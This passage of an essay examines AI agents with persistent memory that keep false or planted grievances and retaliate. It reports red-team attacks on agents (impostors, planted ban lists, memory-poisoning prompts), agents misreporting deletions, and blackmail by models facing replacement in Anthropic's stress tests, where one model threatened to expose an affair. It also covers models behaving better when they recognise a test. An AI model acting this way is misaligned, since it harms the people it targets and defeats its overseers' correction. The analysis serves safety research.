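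Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In one condition GPT-4 played as usual, and in the other it had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. Both sides cooperated somewhat more often when GPT-4 made a prediction first, but people's scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ significantly. The experiment did not vary memory length, so it does not show how people respond to an AI system that remembers more.

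Other early language models forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to work by Fontana and colleagues cited in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Unforgiving play is therefore not common to all language models, and a test of one model is a poor guide to how another will play.

### Students with limited memories, and forgetting as forgiveness

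People in a laboratory can also do worse with a longer record. For *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recruited 368 university students to play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each student played against a random, anonymous member of a group of eight. The screen showed the two players' moves from their latest rounds against each other, with the number of rounds shown ranging from none to four. Because students could not recognise one another, they could not add to this record from memory.

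Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent among students who saw no history. In the second half of the experiment, it was highest among those who saw two rounds, at about 60 per cent, significantly higher than among those who saw none or four. Four rounds is still a short memory, so the study can't show how people would behave if they saw 80. But the pattern resembles Liu and colleagues' results for weaker agents, which also cooperated most with a short history.

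Ma and colleagues found that students with a longer record of unbroken cooperation were less likely to betray their partner. But a longer record also kept defections in view for longer, and students gave bad moves more weight than good ones. Students who saw only one round restarted cooperation most easily after unbroken mutual defection.

The researchers fitted a formula to these effects. For a partner with a perfect record, it gives a 91 per cent chance of cooperation with a two-round memory and 99 per cent with a four-round memory. For a partner who cooperated only half the time, the longer memory lowers the chance from about 80 to 76 per cent. Longer memory therefore helps partners with a clean record and harms those with a poor one. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' invented logs helped their agents, while the real logs did not.

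Forgetting can therefore have the same effect as forgiveness. Suppose an agent defects for as long as it can see any defection by its partner. A partner who wants to make up for a mistake must cooperate without reward until the mistake leaves the log. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner earns 0 in each of those rounds instead of the 1 point it would get by defecting. It loses 2 points in total if the agent remembers two rounds, and 80 if the agent remembers 80. Few partners would persist for that long, and one that could see only the last few rounds would soon have no record of why it was being punished.

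Deleting old records also makes it harder to tell an accident from a habit. One defection in 80 rounds is probably a slip, but an agent that sees only two rounds can't tell whether it is one of many. In the public goods game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with 80 rounds of history, noted that some players had occasionally deviated, judged that the group mostly cooperated, and kept contributing. An agent that can weigh the record this way doesn't need to forget, though a short window would have been safer for the models that collapsed.

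### Reputations that outlast a game

The prisoner's dilemma gives players little room to form opinions of each other. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tested agents with memory closer to the persistent memory of a commercial assistant. The agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, played 188 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions while two evil players secretly sabotage them. Only one good player, called Merlin, knows who the evil players are, and Merlin has to hide this because the evil side can still win by identifying Merlin. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, everyone discusses it and votes, and the chosen players secretly make the mission succeed or fail.

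After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about themselves and the others. In later games, they received their notes about the other players. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row and referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted the favourable words each agent had received in the notes by game 20, then compared the top two agents with the bottom two over the remaining games. The top two joined approved teams 46 per cent more often, or 38 per cent more often excluding teams they had proposed themselves.

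An agent that keeps a player off a team because of an earlier game is withholding something over past conduct, which fits the definition of retaliation. But that conduct depended largely on chance. All five agents ran on the same model, and the game assigned their roles at random each time, so a player who had been evil in one game was no more likely to be evil in the next. If the reputations caused the difference, the agents were rewarding and penalising one another for randomly assigned roles.

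The figures cannot establish that cause because they compare four players in a single series. The players' names and seating could also have contributed. Some agents saw the problem. In game 35, an agent called Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil, and another suggested choosing a new pair.

Players can also build a good reputation in order to cheat later. In a smaller set of games, Ellawela varied how long the model reasoned before acting. Evil players let early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones after winning trust, in nine of the twelve games with medium or high reasoning and in 27 of 76 other games with low reasoning. These players built trust within one game, but others could use the same tactic over a longer period against an agent that keeps notes for months.

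### Newer models

Tests of models released in 2025 and 2026 have produced mixed results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This result is encouraging, but a general tendency to cooperate does not show how a model will treat a partner that has already defected.

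Small changes in a prompt may also affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while changing how the prompt describes the players, the rules and the memory of earlier rounds. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same payoffs with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Both run each condition 30 times, ten times as often as Liu and colleagues did. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments across the full range of history lengths on the strongest models of 2026, and a study that did so would need similar checks.

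Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting six recent models to cooperate. In games played only once, the models consistently defected, with or without extended reasoning. Repeating the game gave them a reason to cooperate, but this helped far less when partners changed between rounds.

When partners change, an agent has to rely on a record of what its new partner did to others. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a bare list of defections can mislead the agent because the list doesn't show whether a player was punishing a cheat or cheating an honest partner. To tell these apart, the agent also needs to know whom the player was facing and how that opponent had behaved before. Without this context, it may punish the players who enforce the rules.

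The most effective methods in *CoopEval* were contracts, in which players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does, and mediators, to which players hand over their decisions. A contract can make cheating unprofitable in the first round, before either player has a record of the other.

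## False and planted grievances, and who controls the record

In most repeated-game experiments, software writes the log of past moves, so the log is accurate unless the researchers falsify it. An agent that works among people usually writes its own notes from conversations in which someone may be confused or lying. A stored grievance can therefore misdescribe an event, blame the wrong person, or record something that somebody made up. In February 2026, researchers who spent two weeks trying to break a set of agents found all three problems.

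### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun also ran on. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could send email and chat on Discord. Like Rathbun, each could rewrite its own memory files and instructions.

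Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. Most of them did not operate the agent they talked to. OpenClaw's developers advise against giving untrusted people this kind of access, so a careful operator would have had fewer problems. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures could happen, and did not try to measure how often. People prompted most of what the agents did.

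### The wrong event

Natalie Shapira, the lead author, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but revealed on Discord that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It reported that the secret was gone, but it had only wiped the email software on its own machine. Chris Wendler, Ash's operator, could still read the message on the email provider's website, and he had to reinstall the software.

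The next day, Wendler asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook. A day later, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on its "arrests" list. The entry accused Ash of having "accessed and deleted confidential information (Natalie's password) without authorization" and called this credential theft.

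Almost every part of the charge was wrong. Shapira had given Ash the password herself, she had asked for the deletion and confirmed it, and the email still existed. The entry also left out Wendler, the one person with a good reason to complain. Ash had disabled his email without asking him. The other agent probably got the story from Ash's post, which had appeared the day before. If so, it relied on an account by an agent that had misreported its own actions. Shapira and colleagues warn that such misreports create a false record that people and other systems may use to make later decisions.

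If the other agent never acted on the entry, the entry was not a grievance in the sense used here. It would have become one if, for example, that agent had refused to share files with anyone on the list.

### The wrong person

In another test, a researcher who was not Ash's operator kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and refused to deal with them further. The researcher then pretended to be Wendler. In the same channel, Ash detected the deception by comparing the account's permanent ID with the earlier one. In a new private channel, it could not see the earlier exchange and accepted the impostor as its operator. It then deleted its memory, its character file and its records of dealings with people, and gave the impostor administrative control.

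Ash's suspicion was correct, but it didn't carry over to the next conversation, where the person Ash had suspected was able to erase its records. The same confusion could also harm an innocent person, because if an impostor behaves badly under someone else's name, the agent may record the offence under that name.

An agent can mistake its own messages for another agent's. Flux thought its own Discord messages came from a second copy of itself, and posted its source code so it could compare itself with the supposed copy. It corrected the mistake in about six minutes, and nobody was harmed. But an agent that kept notes on other agents' mistakes could have recorded some of its own as theirs.

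Doug and Mira did better when a researcher emailed them claiming to be Andy, their operator, and alleging that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both refused to believe it, but they checked the story by messaging the Discord account that the email said had been stolen, and accepted the reply that Andy was still using it. They would have reached the same conclusion if the accusation had been true.

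### The invented event

The study's clearest case of punishment for an invented offence began when a researcher called Negev persuaded Ash to help write rules for a Discord server. Ash saved a link to the rules in its memory, but Negev could still edit them. He later added a list of banned members with made-up reasons, such as violence or breaches of privacy. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira.

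Ash was following a record somebody else had written and had no quarrel with these people. Agents in the repeated games also changed their behaviour when researchers replaced real histories with invented ones. Ash sent the link to another agent without being asked, so a false accusation in the rules could have spread.

After the two weeks ended, Shapira tested whether Ash would spread an accusation directly. Pretending to be Wendler, she told it that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Wendler and all Jews, and instructed it to warn as many people and agents as possible. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation did not damage anyone's reputation. Ash emailed its contacts and others, reaching out to more than 50 agents according to the study's log. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented it.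 Within minutes, several people had asked Shapira about the message. An agent that simply saved the warning would have had a record of a grievance against Harasha and no sign that it was false.

Agents with poor memory also depend on other people to tell them what happened. Ash once began a private conversation with a researcher called Aditya and had no record of their argument the night before. When Aditya gave it a transcript, Ash accepted it at once, listed its own mistakes and apologised. The transcript was genuine, but Aditya wanted something from Ash. He then said that Ash's failures had made him late, and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

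The agents doubted some of what they read. One refused each time a researcher called Sam tried to get it to broadcast a false alarm to other agents. Some of the warnings agents shared were accurate. Shapira had asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the two compared notes, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was "running the same pattern on both of us" to find out about their systems. Mira replied that it would refuse such requests from Shapira in future.

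The shared record described something Shapira had really done and led only to more caution about one kind of request, which is how a record of bad conduct ought to work. But the researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it in later sessions. Ash, by contrast, had a lasting link to a document full of false accusations.

### Companies that want assistants to remember them

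Outsiders already try to write to the memories of commercial assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that in 60 days of email traffic it had found more than 50 different prompts meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The prompts came from 31 legitimate businesses in 14 industries, including health, finance and law.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some behaviour that people had reported earlier. All the prompts were promotional, so they show that ordinary companies see a commercial advantage in altering what an assistant remembers, but they are not evidence that anyone is planting grievances. A company willing to have itself recorded as trustworthy might also want a rival recorded as dishonest, and the assistant would be no better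 able to check the second claim than the first.

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. In the study of ChatGPT's memory mentioned earlier, though, the system had written nearly all the entries without being asked, so an unfamiliar one is normal. A user would have to judge each entry by its content, and a short planted note that a certain shop ignores complaints might look like something the user had once mentioned.

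### DeChant's account of the risks

DeChant wrote about these problems in January 2025, before such agents were common. His subject is episodic memory, an agent's records of particular events it took part in or witnessed. He expects it to help people monitor agents and explain the agents' actions, but he also describes four risks.

Memory could help an agent deceive people over a long period, because the agent would have to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that keep notes for months. He also worries that agents will retain things people want forgotten, and that they will learn enough about their own situation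 to recognise when someone is testing them.

The fourth risk, unpredictability, is the most relevant to false grievances. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbour's flat to get sugar, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission first. The entry on the "arrests" list contains a similar mistake, since it records that Ash deleted something but not that Shapira had asked it to.

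To reduce these risks, DeChant proposes that people be able to understand an agent's memories and that users be able to add and delete them. DeChant also proposes that the memories be separable from the rest of the system and that the agent not be able to edit them.

### Ash and the six researchers

A dispute about Ash's own records is a good test of these principles. Ash had posted a document on Discord and Moltbook about its first week of emailing people, naming six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained publicly that this violated his privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name.

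Alex had a fair complaint, but he also wanted to see how far guilt would push the agent, so he rejected each offer and demanded more. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. It then agreed to leave the server and said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept replying whenever someone new spoke to it. It refused to delete its whole memory file. Meanwhile, another researcher, Adam, found that Ash could still identify Alex, although it had claimed that "the record is gone", because the names were still in its context window.

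Wendler ended the dispute by telling Ash that this was its server and that it should kick out whoever wanted it to leave. This gave Ash permission to retaliate against someone whose original complaint was legitimate. Ash replied only that it would stay.

**People should be able to understand the memories.** Ash's memory was ordinary text, and the researchers could reconstruct every change to it day by day, so they could compare its claims with its files. But when Alex asked to see the memory file, Ash refused to show him all of it and instead offered a list of what it had removed. DeChant's principle is meant for users, and Alex was only someone the file described. A readable entry can also be false, as the one on the "arrests" list was.

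**Users should be able to add and delete memories.** Ash let people without that right do this. The impostor had it delete everything, and Negev could change the rules it relied on. DeChant's principle would exclude both, but only if the agent could reliably identify its user. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents cannot. Even a genuine user could abuse the power. DeChant suggests that users might add records of events the agent never experienced, as examples to follow or avoid. An operator could add a grievance against a personal enemy in the same way.

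**The memories should be separable from the rest of the system.** Ash's files met this standard, since Ash could remove the researchers' names from them without changing the model. The names stayed in the open conversation, however, and the people who had read the post still knew them. A separate store makes deletion possible, but deletion only works if the agent can't find the information anywhere else.

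**The agent should not be able to edit its memories.** Ash could change all of its files. Without that access, the impostor could not have talked it into wiping them, and Alex would have had to take his complaint to Wendler. That would have been slower, but Wendler could have removed the names without giving in to the later demands. The rule would not have stopped the false bans, because Negev wrote the list in a document outside Ash's memory. It also would not stop an agent from misunderstanding an event when first recording it.

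DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping the agent from doing so, because a store that is easy for users to edit is also easier for the agent to edit. One compromise would be to let the agent attach a dated correction to an entry without erasing the original. A strict reading of his rule would forbid even that, because he says an agent should not add to its memories either. Naming the source of each entry would also help, since "Negev says that Natalie was violent" is much easier to check than "Natalie was violent".

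### Whether deletion works

In July 2025, Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalisation team, said that users could delete any memory in ChatGPT's settings or tell the chatbot what to forget, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, found that month that asking did not always work. Her *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* reports that assistants sometimes deleted a memory when her team asked. At other times their replies suggested that it was gone, and only further questioning revealed that they still had it and were withholding it.

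Bogen does not say in her essay how often this happened. A reader tried to reproduce the result with ChatGPT, failed, and asked her for the transcript. A chatbot's explanation of its own memory is weak evidence because it may be made up. Repeating the deleted fact is stronger evidence, but the chatbot might have gotten the fact from an old chat rather than the deleted entry. A better test would be to give an assistant an invented detail it could not guess, delete the detail everywhere, and then ask about it many times in new conversations.

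Users can't reliably find out whether an assistant has forgotten something by asking it. Ash wrongly reported a deletion twice, once about the password and once about the researchers' names. Bogen also found that the hidden instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, told it never to confirm that it had forgotten a memory. This prevents false assurances but leaves users without an answer. The settings page may not give a full answer either. Tech Policy Press' *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* points out that when a user asks ChatGPT what it knows about their personal life, its reply does not fully match the saved memories in the settings.

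Deleted facts probably come back because the system has more than one copy. Suppose a neighbour tells ChatGPT that Petra Holm, the invented user from the first section, scratched his car, and later learns that a delivery driver did it. To remove the accusation, he would have to look in several places, according to OpenAI's instructions, which are more recent than Bogen's tests.

| Where the accusation is | What the neighbour can do | What this leaves behind |
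|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Choose "Don't mention this again" | The original source |
| Saved memory | Delete the entry | Mentions in past chats |
| The original chat | Delete the chat | Any separate saved memory |
| An email in a connected account | Disconnect the account | Past chats that already used the email |

Switching memory off doesn't delete the chats. If he switches it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them, and the accusation could return. He could also tell ChatGPT that it was wrong about Petra. This might work better than deleting one copy, because the correction could lead ChatGPT to disregard the others.

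### Records in someone else's agent

Petra could do none of this herself. OpenAI describes memory controls for account holders, parents of linked teenage accounts and administrators of workplace accounts. Ahmed told Axios that "Your memories are only visible to you". That restriction protects the neighbour's privacy, but it also means that Petra can't see what his assistant has recorded about her.

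In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. The regulation does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, so Petra would have a clearer claim against her bank, if its agent had a false note about her, than against her neighbour.

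She would also need to know there was something to ask about, and the operator might not know either. During the two weeks, Shapira asked Doug and Mira to remember their conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added to it after every exchange, without telling Andy. An operator in his position could tell someone, mistakenly but in good faith, that his agent kept no file on them.

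Shapira and colleagues list several parties who might owe compensation if a false record causes harm, including the person who made the request, the operator, the developers of the agent software and the company behind the model. They cite legal scholars who would hold companies that develop AI applications liable for defective design, or make them give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. Either approach might compensate Petra after she had lost a job or a loan, but neither would help her correct the record beforehand.

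A right to correct records also needs some protection against abuse, since people with a bad record have the most to gain from changing it. Aditya told Jarvis that a bank account number in its operator's stored email was wrong and asked it to alter the message. Jarvis refused, despite several attempts to persuade it. That was right, but someone with a genuine correction would have been refused too. An operator is better placed to judge, because he can ask for evidence and check it outside the conversation. Scott Shambaugh had no operator to turn to when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, because he did not know who was running it.

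## When a threat of retaliation can deter

People often keep promises that no court would enforce, because they expect to suffer if they break them. Economists and political scientists have studied when that expectation is strong enough to make people keep their promises, and the best argument for building AI systems that retaliate comes from their work.

### The argument for retaliation

A threat deters only people who believe it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's view from the 1960s that whoever makes a threat must communicate resolve and limit their own later choices, as well as having the means to hurt someone. Suppose a shop announces that it will prosecute every thief. Going to court over a chocolate bar costs more than the bar, so a thief may expect the manager to ignore the theft. If the shop's contract obliges its security firm to report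 every theft, the manager no longer has that choice and the threat becomes believable.

Such commitments could be easy to make with software. An operator could program a purchasing agent to stop ordering from any supplier that ships faulty goods, and publish the rule in advance. Suppliers would still need some assurance that the operator would not quietly change the rule.

Robert Frank, another economist, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger can make a threat believable. A man who spends a day and a hundred pounds pursuing someone who stole ten pounds from him seems foolish afterwards, but thieves who know about his temper will leave him alone. His temper deters them only if they know about it beforehand. MJ Rathbun's personality file included an instruction not to stand down, but Scott Shambaugh could not have considered this when he refused the agent's code, because the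 operator released the file only after the attack.

Retaliation also protects cooperative players from exploitation. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won twice. Axelrod thought it did well because it was quick both to punish and to forgive, and because other players could easily recognise the rule. Payne describes a more recent tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously among hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited players who did not hit back.

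In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages and associations that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In these communities, a member who broke a rule usually received a small penalty at first and a larger one for repeated or serious offences. The people who watched for offences answered to the other members, and members had cheap ways to settle disputes. A small first penalty does little harm to someone who misunderstood the rule, and it still shows everyone that somebody is checking.

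An AI system that followed this advice would warn people before punishing them, punish lightly, stop when they complied and let them contest the charge. Rathbun did none of this before it published an attack on Shambaugh over a single refusal.

### How false accusations weaken a threat

All four arguments assume that punishment falls mainly on people who did something wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent cuts off suppliers that it believes have cheated. A supplier gains *g* by cheating, and losing the agent's custom costs it *F*. The agent cuts off a supplier that cheated with probability *p*, and an honest one, by mistake, with probability *q*. The cheat can expect *g* − *pF* and the honest supplier −*qF*, so honesty pays better when

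*F* × (*p* − *q*) > *g*

How well the threat deters depends on the difference between the two probabilities. A supplier that expects to lose the agent's business even if it is honest might as well cheat. The table shows what happens when cheating gains the supplier 10 and the agent catches it half the time.

| Chance of punishing an honest supplier | Extra expected loss from cheating, with a penalty of 40 | Penalty needed to deter | Average loss to an honest supplier at that penalty |
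|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | More than 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 18 | More than 22 | About 1 |
| 30% | 8 | More than 50 | About 15 |
| 50% | 0 | No penalty is enough | – |

A penalty of 40 still deters cheating when the error rate is 5 per cent, because the extra loss of 18 from cheating exceeds the gain of 10. At a 30 per cent error rate, the agent would need a penalty above 50 to deter cheating, and honest suppliers would then lose an average of over 15 each, more than a supplier gains by cheating.

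Persistent memory can change both probabilities. A record of who cheated last year helps an agent catch repeat offenders, which raises *p*, but a false or planted record raises *q*. The agent Ash removed people from a Discord server for offences that a researcher had made up. Because their behaviour had no effect on whether Ash punished them, the bans could not have encouraged anyone to behave better.

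Whether a threat deters depends on the target's own estimate of the probabilities. Marvin von Hagen thought that Bing Chat had almost no chance of harming him, so its threats did not stop him. A customer who does not know that her bank's agent keeps notes about her can't be deterred by them, although the notes may still lead the bank to refuse her a loan.

### Blackmail by models facing replacement

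Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would threaten a person to avoid being replaced. Nolan (2025) describes the set-up in a Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*. Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and learned from internal emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In practice, it could either accept its replacement or use the affair to prevent it.

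Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, some with a company executive as the target. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the target 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a message quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Claude Opus 4 warned the man that everyone concerned would receive evidence of his affair, then added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

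This threat did not involve a grudge. The model had no history of disputes with the man, and his affair had not harmed it. It used the affair as leverage. If he had cancelled the wipe, the model would have had no further reason to expose him. A system that held a grudge might expose him anyway, because he had planned to replace it.

The threat also has the weakness that Schelling and Frank described. Exposing the affair after the wipe would not bring the model back, so an executive might reasonably doubt that the model would follow through. To make the threat believable, the model would have to arrange for the emails to go out automatically. The published rates measure how often models attempted blackmail, not whether they would have carried out their threats.

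In a harsher version of the test, the executive was in danger and the model could cancel the alert that would have saved him. Most models cancelled it when the company planned to replace them and the executive's plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". This version does not involve deterrence, because the executive could not comply with a demand once he was dead.

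Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning stated that it was in a real deployment than when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic put the rates at 55 per cent and 6.5 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that the model was simply giving the researchers the drama they wanted. It does not prove that the belief caused the blackmail, because Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model had written and did not control what it believed.

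Critics objected to how researchers ran such tests and what people concluded from them. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's intentions, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in the animals. As Transformer reports, they also found that many scheming studies lacked hypotheses and control conditions, though they added that not every criticism applied to every study.

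Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, told Transformer that his team built the scenario by closing off the model's options until the harmful one looked best. If a model planned to email the chief executive, for example, the researchers added a line putting him on a plane and out of reach. Lynch denied that this amounted to telling the model to blackmail anyone, saying it could always accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, pointed out that Anthropic had always described it as a stress test.

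Lynch is right that the models had a harmless choice and usually rejected it. But a rate of 96 per cent, measured after researchers removed the milder ways to object, is no guide to how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail someone. Anthropic acknowledged this, and that its prompts placed the important facts unusually close together. Mentioning an affair next to news of the replacement comes close to telling the model to use it. José Orallo, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that safety researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and why it happens.

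### What newer models do

According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has a perfect score on this test, meaning it never resorts to blackmail. They now think the earlier blackmail came mainly from the models' initial training, and that Anthropic's safety training failed to remove it because that training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

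Their experiments suggest that the reasons given in the training examples matter more than the actions. Training a model on well-behaved responses to very similar scenarios reduced its misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote those responses to include the model's thinking about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text.

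The perfect scores are less reassuring because the models may recognise the test. Willison (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention an experiment that suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Recognising the test seems to explain some of the good behaviour, but 7 per cent is still far below the rate for Claude Opus 4.

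Lynch and colleagues also looked for new problems in 14 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Their main examples involve agents that secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled records or coached an employee to leak information. Harm done in secret cannot deter anyone, and none of these agents relied on a threat.

### Whether rivals believed the threats

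The blackmail rates also don't measure how a target would respond. Payne, of King's College London, studied both sides of a threat by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

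The software gave the players a memory in which old moves faded, but if a rival had gone far beyond what it announced, that betrayal stayed prominent for the rest of the game. The table shows how rivals rated each model's recent announcements and how often the model won, excluding games against itself.

| Model | Rated highly credible | Rated not credible | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
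|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 8% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 9% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 21% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

These ratings were reasonable, since Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in almost three-quarters of turns and Gemini in only half. But threats seldom made a rival back down, even when they came from a believable player. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats, demonstrations and strikes. The rival de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after only 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. Judging how weak the threats were would also require knowing how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

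Credibility alone did not help GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it repeatedly said it would show restraint and then did. Its rivals believed it and took advantage, even though it had the larger nuclear arsenal, because they thought attacking it carried little risk of punishment.

Gemini, by contrast, treated unpredictability as a deliberate strategy and wrote that its reputation was "a tool, not just a trait". Schelling described how seeming irrational can make an extreme threat believable, but a threat also implies a promise not to punish a target that complies. A rival that expects Gemini to escalate whatever happens has no reason to hold back. Unpredictability raises the chance of punishment for rivals that comply as well as for those that don't, so it doesn't necessarily give them more reason to comply.

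The record of a rival's past conduct could also mislead. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took. Based on this pattern, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. A random accident built into the simulation then turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini's account of its opponent's past behaviour was accurate, but its prediction did not allow for the approaching deadline. People who rely on an agent's peaceful history could make the same mistake if the agent is about to permanently lose something.

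In 86 per cent of games, the software accidentally replaced a player's move with a harsher one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. The rival could not tell the accident from a deliberate attack, so some of the retaliation punished moves nobody had chosen.

Eight of the available options were concessions, but no model ever chose one, so no threat could win a concession. The most conciliatory move any model made was a return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of turns. Payne suggests that the models' training may discourage surrender, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scenarios probably contributed, since some included warnings that players could lose allies by backing down or that an opportunity might not come again.

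People may respond to threats differently from language models. In another study that Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The nuclear games are therefore better evidence about threats between agents than about threats against people. Even between agents, only a different test could show whether the threat of a modest penalty, such as the loss of a customer, deters better than the threat of a nuclear strike.

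### What an agent has to lose

Retaliation normally hurts the person who carries it out too. A trader who cuts off a cheat loses a customer, and a player using grim trigger gives up every later gain from cooperation. This loss makes the threat less believable, but it also discourages people from retaliating over minor offenses.

Rathbun had no such reason, because it had no job or friends to lose and its operator paid for the computing. Such an agent can make believable threats because it loses nothing by carrying them out. It is also hard to punish. Players in repeated games restrain themselves because each can hurt the other, but an agent that can hurt people without being hurt itself lacks this restraint on what it demands.

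Shambaugh makes a similar argument on The Shamblog. He contrasts Rathbun with Ars Technica, which had published invented quotations attributed to him. The magazine's senior AI reporter apologised, and the magazine issued a statement that drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh regards this as the system working, because Ars Technica had a reputation to protect and readers knew whom to blame. He describes the agent as "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". If Rathbun's reputation suffered, its operator could rename it or start a new copy with no record of the attack.

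Rathbun made part of this argument itself in a comment quoted on The Shamblog. It wrote that a boss could correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, then asked what an operator could do to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can also take away the agent's accounts and tools or shut it down. These measures prevent further harm, but they deter the agent only if expecting them changes its behaviour beforehand.

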